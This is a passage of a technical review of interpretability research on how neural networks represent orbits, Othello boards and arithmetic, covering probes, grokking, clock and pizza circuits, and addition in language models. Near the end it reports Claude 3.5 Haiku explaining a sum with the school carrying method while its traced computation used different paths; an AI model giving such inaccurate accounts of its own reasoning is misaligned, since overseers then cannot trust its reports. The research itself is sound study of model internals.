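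The approximation can fail for elongated orbits. The smallest and most elongated orbits in the data come within 0.1 of the star, where the acceleration is 100 but the formula gives only about 19. If the test included many such points, the formula alone could not reach an R² of 0.999. The long-context network also counts against this explanation, because it predicts at least as well but its force score is only 0.9. The probe therefore shows something about how the short-context network arranges its information.

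However, Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. Both are 1 here, because the current position determines the force exactly. A high score can therefore show that the force is available in linear form, but not that the network inferred anything hidden. Even an untrained network might make the force available in this form if its neurons respond to many different functions of position. Liu and colleagues compare context lengths but do not report scores for an untrained network or for the three-position formula.

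The equal masses also matter for prediction. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network with a context of two could not predict the third position accurately. It would need at least one more position to measure the acceleration. The short context therefore suits the simplified problem but would not fix the original experiment.

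### Activations before and after fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and dispute the original conclusion more directly. They argue that fine-tuning the whole network changes the representations it is supposed to measure. When they kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe on its activations, the probe's force predictions had a 0.91 correlation with the true values on 50 test sets outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45.

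They also compared the activations before and after fine-tuning. The early layers barely changed, but the deeper layers lost some information about speed and distance but kept the information about mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a fair objection to the solar-system test, but Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with varied stars, and the results were no better.

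The evidence for Newton's law in the unmodified network is also weaker than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The probe's average error was about 25 per cent. The formula that symbolic regression found for the probe contained 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the star's mass multiplies 1/r². The baseline, a linear probe on raw positions, is also weak. Force is a nonlinear function of position, so this probe would do badly even if the force were easy to calculate.

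Both results can be correct, because the probe of Internò and colleagues tests whether the network contains information about the force, and the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that information to learn a new task. Neither probe shows whether the network uses that information to predict the next position.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this kind of test on energy and angular momentum, which stay constant along an orbit. They trained networks to predict the next state of various physical systems and found the direction in the activations along which a linear probe read the conserved quantity. They then replaced the component along that direction with its value from another run. For a pendulum, the probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the replacement had practically no effect on the predicted next state. The result was the same for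 angular momentum in a system with a central force, and for energy in a planetary system, where the probe's R² was 0.80.

The network did not need the energy, because it received the complete state as input. Liao and Cao also changed only one direction at a time, so another copy of the information could have hidden an effect. The result does not directly apply to force, which step-by-step prediction needs in some form, but the probes for forces and ellipses need the same causal test.

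Results for larger physics models are mixed. Researchers have changed the simulations produced by a transformer by editing its activations, a method they call *physics steering*. The transformer was trained on simulated equations, and a few directions in its activations correspond to recognisable physical phenomena. By contrast, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that networks trained on video spread information about motion over many dimensions. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics under 25 sets of conditions. Pretraining, more varied data and larger models helped in some conditions but did not make the models reliably accurate outside their training conditions.

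### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have done the missing causal test in the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. A new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the player then turns over all the trapped discs. The record of a game lists only the squares played. To find the legal moves from this record, a player has to work out the colour of every disc, and some discs change colour many times.

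In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such records to predict legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network has 25 million weights, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its moves were almost always legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible explanations: the network exploited superficial statistics of the move lists, or it kept track of the board.

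Li and colleagues trained probes that recovered the full board from the network's activations. They then changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. The later layers therefore use the encoded board to choose moves.

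The original probes were nonlinear, which left open whether they had computed part of the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this later in 2023 by showing that a linear probe works well if it labels each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, but not if it labels discs as black or white. Let s be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product s × p is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, but a linear probe cannot multiply two quantities that it reads from the activations. The first labelling is useful to the network because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Editing the activations along these linear directions also changed the predicted moves as expected.

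### Partial rules for turning over discs

A short algorithm can update the board. From the new disc, it moves in each of the eight directions over the opponent's discs, and if it reaches one of the player's own, it turns over everything in between. A transformer cannot repeat a step an unlimited number of times within one prediction, but an Othello board is small enough to list every case. For example, if a player has just moved to D3, D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 holds one of the player's own, then the disc on D4 changes colour. Counting every starting square, direction and number of trapped discs gives 960 such patterns, which neurons could check in parallel.

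A 2024 LessWrong post by jylin04 and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concludes that the network computes the board roughly in this way, with many partial rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to describe what individual neurons respond to. The questions are about what the squares contain, which discs have just changed colour and which square a player has just played on.

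Othello-GPT can have both heuristics and a coherent world model, although Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 post as evidence of heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". The editing experiments show that the board is an intermediate step between the move list and the predicted moves, much as a carry is in column addition. The partial rules describe how the network computes that step. Written as code, Othello-GPT would have a short outline (update the board, then find the legal moves), but each part would contain a long list of special cases. The short algorithm would still work on a larger board, but the 960 patterns would miss every line of more than six trapped discs.

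### Enough of the board to find legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million Othello games and applied the inductive bias probe. They gave every board a random label, fine-tuned on 100 positions and checked whether different move orders that led to the same board received the same prediction. The transformer chose a legal top move 99.9 per cent of the time, but scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

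Many different boards allow the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat these boards as equivalent. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All the other architectures also scored higher when the moves differed. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, which is all their training rewarded.

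Other results from the same experiments suggest that the networks do represent much of the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer on two questions that are not about legal moves. It correctly identified the colour with more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training on Othello. On the question of which half of the board held more black discs, the earlier training raised accuracy from 85.5 to 96.5 per cent.

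Random labels may simply be a harder test than counting discs. A network can count discs from an approximate board, because a few wrong squares rarely change the answer. To pass the inductive bias probe, it has to use only the board and ignore all other information, such as the order of the moves. Even a network that represents the whole board can fail, because its activations also contain other information about the game, and 100 examples may not be enough to show which part matters.

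## How small networks learn to add

Othello-GPT appears to update its board with hundreds of partial rules. Researchers have found a much shorter procedure inside a transformer trained on a simpler task, addition modulo 113. The sum of a and b modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

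In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each number is a single token, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, more than enough to memorise the 3,830 training answers.

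### Grokking

At first the network memorised the training sums. After about 1,400 passes through them, it answered them correctly but still did badly on sums it had not been trained on. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the network had been changing gradually before its seemingly sudden improvement. After working out the network's final method, they went back to earlier stages of training and removed that method's contribution from the network's output. Early on, this made no difference to performance on the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it reduced performance more and more, although the intact network's accuracy on both training and new sums barely changed. The network was therefore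 already replacing memorised answers with computed ones. Accuracy on new sums rose only in the last phase, as what remained of the memorised solution disappeared.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorising needs more weight for every extra sum, whereas a general method needs the same weight for any number of sums, so with enough examples the general method needs less. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters much in this task.

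### Adding angles

The general method places the numbers on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The table that turns tokens into vectors stores the cosine and sine of this angle, called Fourier features, for each number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn doesn't change the position, just as adding 113 doesn't change the answer modulo 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and would not wrap around.

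At k = 14, for example, 50 sits at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after a full turn, which is the position of 17. The network holds cosines and sines instead of angles, so it has to use the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers. These require multiplication. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. The MLP layer completes the calculation. The last table of weights then compares the result with the position of every candidate answer c, which gives c the score

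cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The correct answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less, though sometimes only slightly. At k = 14, numbers that are eight apart are close together on the circle, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. The wrong answers 9 and 25 therefore score 0.998. At k = 35, both are almost opposite the right answer and score −0.990. The network separates right from wrong answers more clearly by adding the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the scores for 50 + 80 are as follows.

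| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, and both still score far below it. The trained network weights the five frequencies somewhat differently. Four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four other frequencies.

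### Evidence from ablation

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. They measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Random guessing gives a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024.

When Nanda and colleagues ablated any one of the five frequencies in the output, the loss rose considerably, but ablating any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. If the network uses this method, its final scores should also depend on only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

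This is much stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score. Nanda and colleagues derived the ten directions from a formula, and the network did better when restricted to them, so most of what the formula leaves out is noise. Their account is incomplete, because a single frequency explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in only 433 of the 512 neurons. They also showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons compute the output from the input.

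The method can be written in a few lines of code that work for any modulus. The network, however, has no token for 113 or any larger number, and its stored cosines and sines are a small lookup table with one row for each number it accepts as input.

### The clock and the pizza

Another network can solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and added angles as above, which they call the clock algorithm. They fixed the other's attention to always give both numbers equal weight, so it could not use attention to multiply. It learned a procedure they call the pizza algorithm.

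The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two positions. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 6 + 10 all give 4. The first two midpoints lie in the direction of 2 o'clock and the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock, so all three are on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by doubling the angle, since twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 o'clock. Doubling the angle needs only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

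The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The score for a candidate c, with modulus p, is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is zero for opposite numbers, so all candidate answers tie. Several frequencies help because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

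When the circles were isolated one at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Some networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Others ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Networks trained on identical data from an exact rule can therefore learn different procedures.

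### How neurons approximate the doubling step

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the neurons do this. They studied transformers with fixed attention, again for addition modulo 59.

Let θ be the angle of a + b on one of the circles, and γ the angle of a candidate c. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, a typical neuron receives cos(θ/2 + φ), where φ is a constant that differs from neuron to neuron. It applies the ReLU, and its output weight multiplies the result by roughly cos(γ + 2φ). The neurons' constants are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates the integral

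∫ max(0, cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ), taken from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, as in introductory calculus. In the main network, the constants for one frequency are 0.054 radians apart on average, so there are about 116 rectangles. For the network's four frequencies, the sum differs from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

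Both descriptions of neural networks therefore apply to this one. Its overall procedure is a short algorithm based on exact identities, but it carries out a central step by fitting, much as a ReLU network approximates a parabola with straight segments. An error of a few per cent does little harm because the network only has to rank the correct answer first, so training puts little pressure on it to make the step exact.

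Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to prove a bound on the error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The proof guarantees an error of at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. This is far above the true error, partly because the proof, like those of Gross and colleagues, can't account for errors that cancel. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. For 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 10 per cent.

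They also explained why the clock formula fits the main network's complete scores better than the pizza formula does (an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86), even though the network uses the pizza algorithm. Most of its neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds to the correct answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak. Comparing only the outputs with the two formulas would therefore have identified the wrong algorithm.

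### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number in that range belongs to both sets.

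This doesn't work directly for 113, because 113 is prime. But each frequency still narrows the answer approximately. At k = 14, the numbers closest to 17 on the circle are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. If a neuron is active only when the answer lies in such a group, its activity rules out most other numbers. Other frequencies form different groups, and the correct answer is the number that fits best in all of them. The clock and pizza algorithms compute these groups differently.

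McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies are enough. If a network adds up equally weighted cosine scores from m frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For a margin of a tenth of the top score and a probability of one half, this gives four frequencies for n = 113 and only 12 for n = 1,000,000. In experiments with one to four layers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception was an MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for its input numbers, which used about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

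*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of circuits and made the stronger claim that fixed and learned attention do not produce distinct circuits at all. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the trigonometric functions that describe a clock also explain 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial pizza example. This is a reason for caution about such comparisons, because a good fit doesn't settle which procedure a network uses. The paper also applied a measure from Zhong and colleagues to networks trained with several learning rules to add modulo 31, and all the networks resembled clocks.

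Part of this disagreement is about how much detail belongs to an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the two versions to one search program written with different data structures. That comparison is reasonable for describing the general method, but the versions give different results when a researcher intervenes. If the researcher leaves only one circle, the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, fails on opposite numbers, so predicting a network's errors requires knowing which version it has.

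### Carrying digits

Modular addition with one token per number avoids carrying, the hard part of ordinary addition. In 55,555 + 44,445, the last column produces a carry, and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry passes through all of them and the answer is 100,000. A transformer that writes the highest digit first has to work out all of these carries before it writes that digit.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. When it received new random sums at every step, it improved equally on training and test sums, without a separate memorising phase. The loss fell in several stages as the network learned the six digits of the answer at different times. When they limited the training data to 700 sums, the network memorised them first and generalised later. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, is therefore an effect of limited data.

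In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez traced how a similar network handles carries. They found that the network splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer. Each stream combines the sum of its own column with information about any carry from the columns to its right. The network's rare errors occur on sums where a carry has to pass through several columns.

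The carry circuit is closer to column addition than a bag of heuristics is, but it has a separate stream for each digit instead of one repeated step. The network has to learn each stream separately, so the circuit is evidence of an algorithm only for numbers of the length the network was trained on.

### From a network to Python code

A recurrent network repeats one step, in which it reads an item and updates a stored vector, called the hidden state, using the same weights each time. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that tries to convert such networks into Python programs automatically.

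MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next it looks for clusters in the hidden states. In a network that added binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which is what one would expect if the network stored two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways to label the clusters with pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. At each position the program does the following, where c and d are the input bits and b is the old carry:

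- the answer bit is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1
- the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

This is column addition in binary. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, which stores approximate values instead of the code's exact bits, so small errors could in principle build up over a long sum.

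Simplifying the weights makes the program easier to read. For a network that summed the last five numbers, the unsimplified program was full of constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program stored the five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The 62 tasks were a favourable selection, because Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS succeeded on addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and on running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

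A network may have learned an algorithm even where MIPS failed to extract one. In some cases the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise put a few wrong entries into the table of updates, so no short formula fit it, though a person could often still see the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network used continuous quantities that don't form clusters. MIPS works best when a network behaves much like a digital program, and the researchers chose small networks and simple tasks to encourage this.

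### Which conditions are necessary

Most of these networks were small, had only one task, and learned an exact rule from error-free examples. Many were also trained with strong weight decay and on a large share of all possible inputs. Researchers have varied some of these conditions.

Whether and how quickly Nanda and colleagues' network generalised depended on the amount of training data and on regularisation. The network failed to generalise within 40,000 passes through the data when it trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the sums modulo 113, but generalised at once with 60 per cent or more. With 30 per cent and no regularisation, meaning no weight decay or other restraint on the weights, it never generalised. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

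Strong weight decay seems necessary for learning the circular method only when there are few training examples. Yip and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the sums with a weight decay of 0.01, a hundredth of Nanda and colleagues' value, and still found the circular method.

Networks can also grok modular addition when the inputs are images instead of tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) showed this by training an image generator on pictures of numbers. In the simplest version, with one fixed picture for each number, the network turned the pictures into periodic features and combined those features using the same trigonometric identities.

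Other studies change the task or the architecture. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained networks to add two to five numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The delay between memorising and generalising was less pronounced when there were more numbers to add. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes that a network whose design removes the freedom to memorise should skip the memorising phase. It also considers multiplication modulo 113, where the non-zero numbers form a cycle of 112 steps. Multiplying two of them means adding their positions in the cycle, so the same method can apply.

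In all these variations, the rule is exact and has a circular structure, and the network has nothing else to learn. The results make it plausible that the circular method is a natural solution for many kinds of networks, but they don't show whether a network would still learn it if sums were a tiny part of its training data.

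## How language models add numbers

Arithmetic problems appear only occasionally in a language model's training text, yet the model learns to complete "226 − 68 =" with 158 in a single forward pass. Researchers have studied how this works in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Meta's Llama 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released between 2021 and 2024. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger, so the error rates below are out of date, and newer models may use other methods.

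Most of this research concerns numbers small enough to fit into one token. Llama 3, for example, has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so it receives 226 as a single token rather than as three digits.

### Partial rules for 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) began by locating the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. While the model processed a problem such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copies information from one position, either a number or the operator, to the equals sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. A linear probe could read the correct answer reliably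 only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Faithfulness compares scores instead of counting correct answers, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit usually answers correctly. If the correct answer were 158, and the circuit gave it a score of 24 but gave 159 a score of 25, the ratio of the scores would be 0.96 even though the circuit's answer was wrong. The test also used only problems that the full model had solved.

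Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons and found that about 200 in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even. These often pass information to later neurons instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

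A few such rules together can identify the answer. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and a neuron for a narrower range could distinguish between them. These rules require no borrowing, whereas column subtraction would require borrowing twice for the same problem.

Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by comparing the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems to which a given rule applies. They counted an overlap of at least 60 per cent as a match. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The threshold is loose, so a neuron's label can be wrong for many problems.

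Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels predict what the neurons do. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to each particular problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The partial loss in the first experiment is what a bag of heuristics should produce, because other rules still support the right answer, whereas removing one step from a single chain would usually make the answer wrong.

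In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The model's mistakes therefore don't come from a shortage of rules.

The available evidence suggests that the rules did not replace an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000 and found that the final set of heuristics built up gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign of the sudden change from memorising to computing that small networks show in modular addition. However, the model was already good at arithmetic at step 23,000, so they could have missed an earlier change.

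Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves and that the model may divide the work differently. They also warn that their conclusion might not hold for models that read one digit at a time, since column arithmetic depends on separating the digits. They never replaced a neuron with a written rule, so the ablations show that the labels identify relevant neurons, but not that the rules alone would produce the right answers. Some neurons also prepare information for later ones, so the bag of heuristics is at least slightly ordered.

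### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 vary in regular waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, they also contain a part that grows steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and described the activation for a number a as

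h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where C is a table of fitted constants. The list in brackets has nine entries, one for a itself and two for each of the four periods. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. On the circle of period 10, for example, 36 and 46 share a position, but 46 is further along the line.

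They tested the description by activation patching. Inserting the real activation for a number into a different sum raised the score of the answer matching the inserted number by up to 8.34. The helix's nine-part approximation raised it by up to 7.21, the circles without the line by up to 6.83, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the number of fitted constants alone does not explain the helix's result.

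Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotation, as small networks do with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of a + b, and later layers convert this helix into an answer. The helix of a + b describes the activations at the last position very well. At some layers, its nine terms work better than the 27 general-purpose directions that capture most of the variation.

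Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied single neurons. With 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons intact and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the sums they tested. They then replaced the input of each intact neuron with a formula made of waves in a, b and a + b, which kept about three quarters of the performance. This is a stronger test than ablation because the formula stands in for what the neuron receives. The general plan is short, but describing how GPT-J carries it out in this way takes about 124,000 fitted constants, 27 for each of 4,587 neurons.

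Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the rotation itself, though they suspect that the MLP layers compute it using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. They studied GPT-J most closely because its neurons are simple, although it got only 80.5 per cent of two-digit sums right, compared with 98.0 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. In Llama, the helix of a + b had a weaker effect on the answer, so they say the clock may be one of several methods working together.

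### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a large set of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influenced the answer. They found two main paths working in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. The first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, so the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

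The second path contains a small lookup table, made up of features that each respond to a particular pair of last digits. Children use the same table in column addition, but they also carry. The model's estimate makes carrying unnecessary if it is less than five away from the true sum.

The lookup step is there because an ordinary neuron cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose that a neuron's input is u(a) + v(b), with one contribution from each number. Then

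[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If the neuron responds only to positive inputs and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate layer of more specific features.

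The researchers checked the trace by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. The first digit stayed the same, which suggests that the two paths are separate. The pattern is not perfect, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. A better experiment would replace the features for last digits 6 and 9 with those for 1 and 4. Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but only 6 + 9 produces a carry. A model that carries should then answer 85, while one that relies on the rough estimate should still answer 95.

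When a user asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own method for calculating them. That is plausible and doesn't require any intent to mislead. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce the answer. However, the trace captures only a fraction of the computation, as Anthropic notes, so it could have missed a carry that contributed to the answer.

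The same last-digit features are active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the year for volume 36 is 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The features for 6 and 9 were active where the model had to predict the year, and replacing them with the features for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model uses the same table where the numbers have a different meaning, so it hasn't just memorised a list of equations.

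### August plus six

Llama similarly reuses its addition to answer questions about months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama does not answer by moving six steps around it.

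To find where this happens, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for combinations of activations that behave like a variable in a proposed algorithm. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either the starting month or the number of months, and the output changed to match in more than 95 per cent of cases. Just after that MLP, changing the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now change the result. Days of the week, hours and ordinary sums gave similar results at the same layer. But the circle of months did not reappear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

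The most convincing evidence comes from copying results between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across many month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer produced different numbers if their sums differed, such as 3 and 15 for March. Copying the result from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

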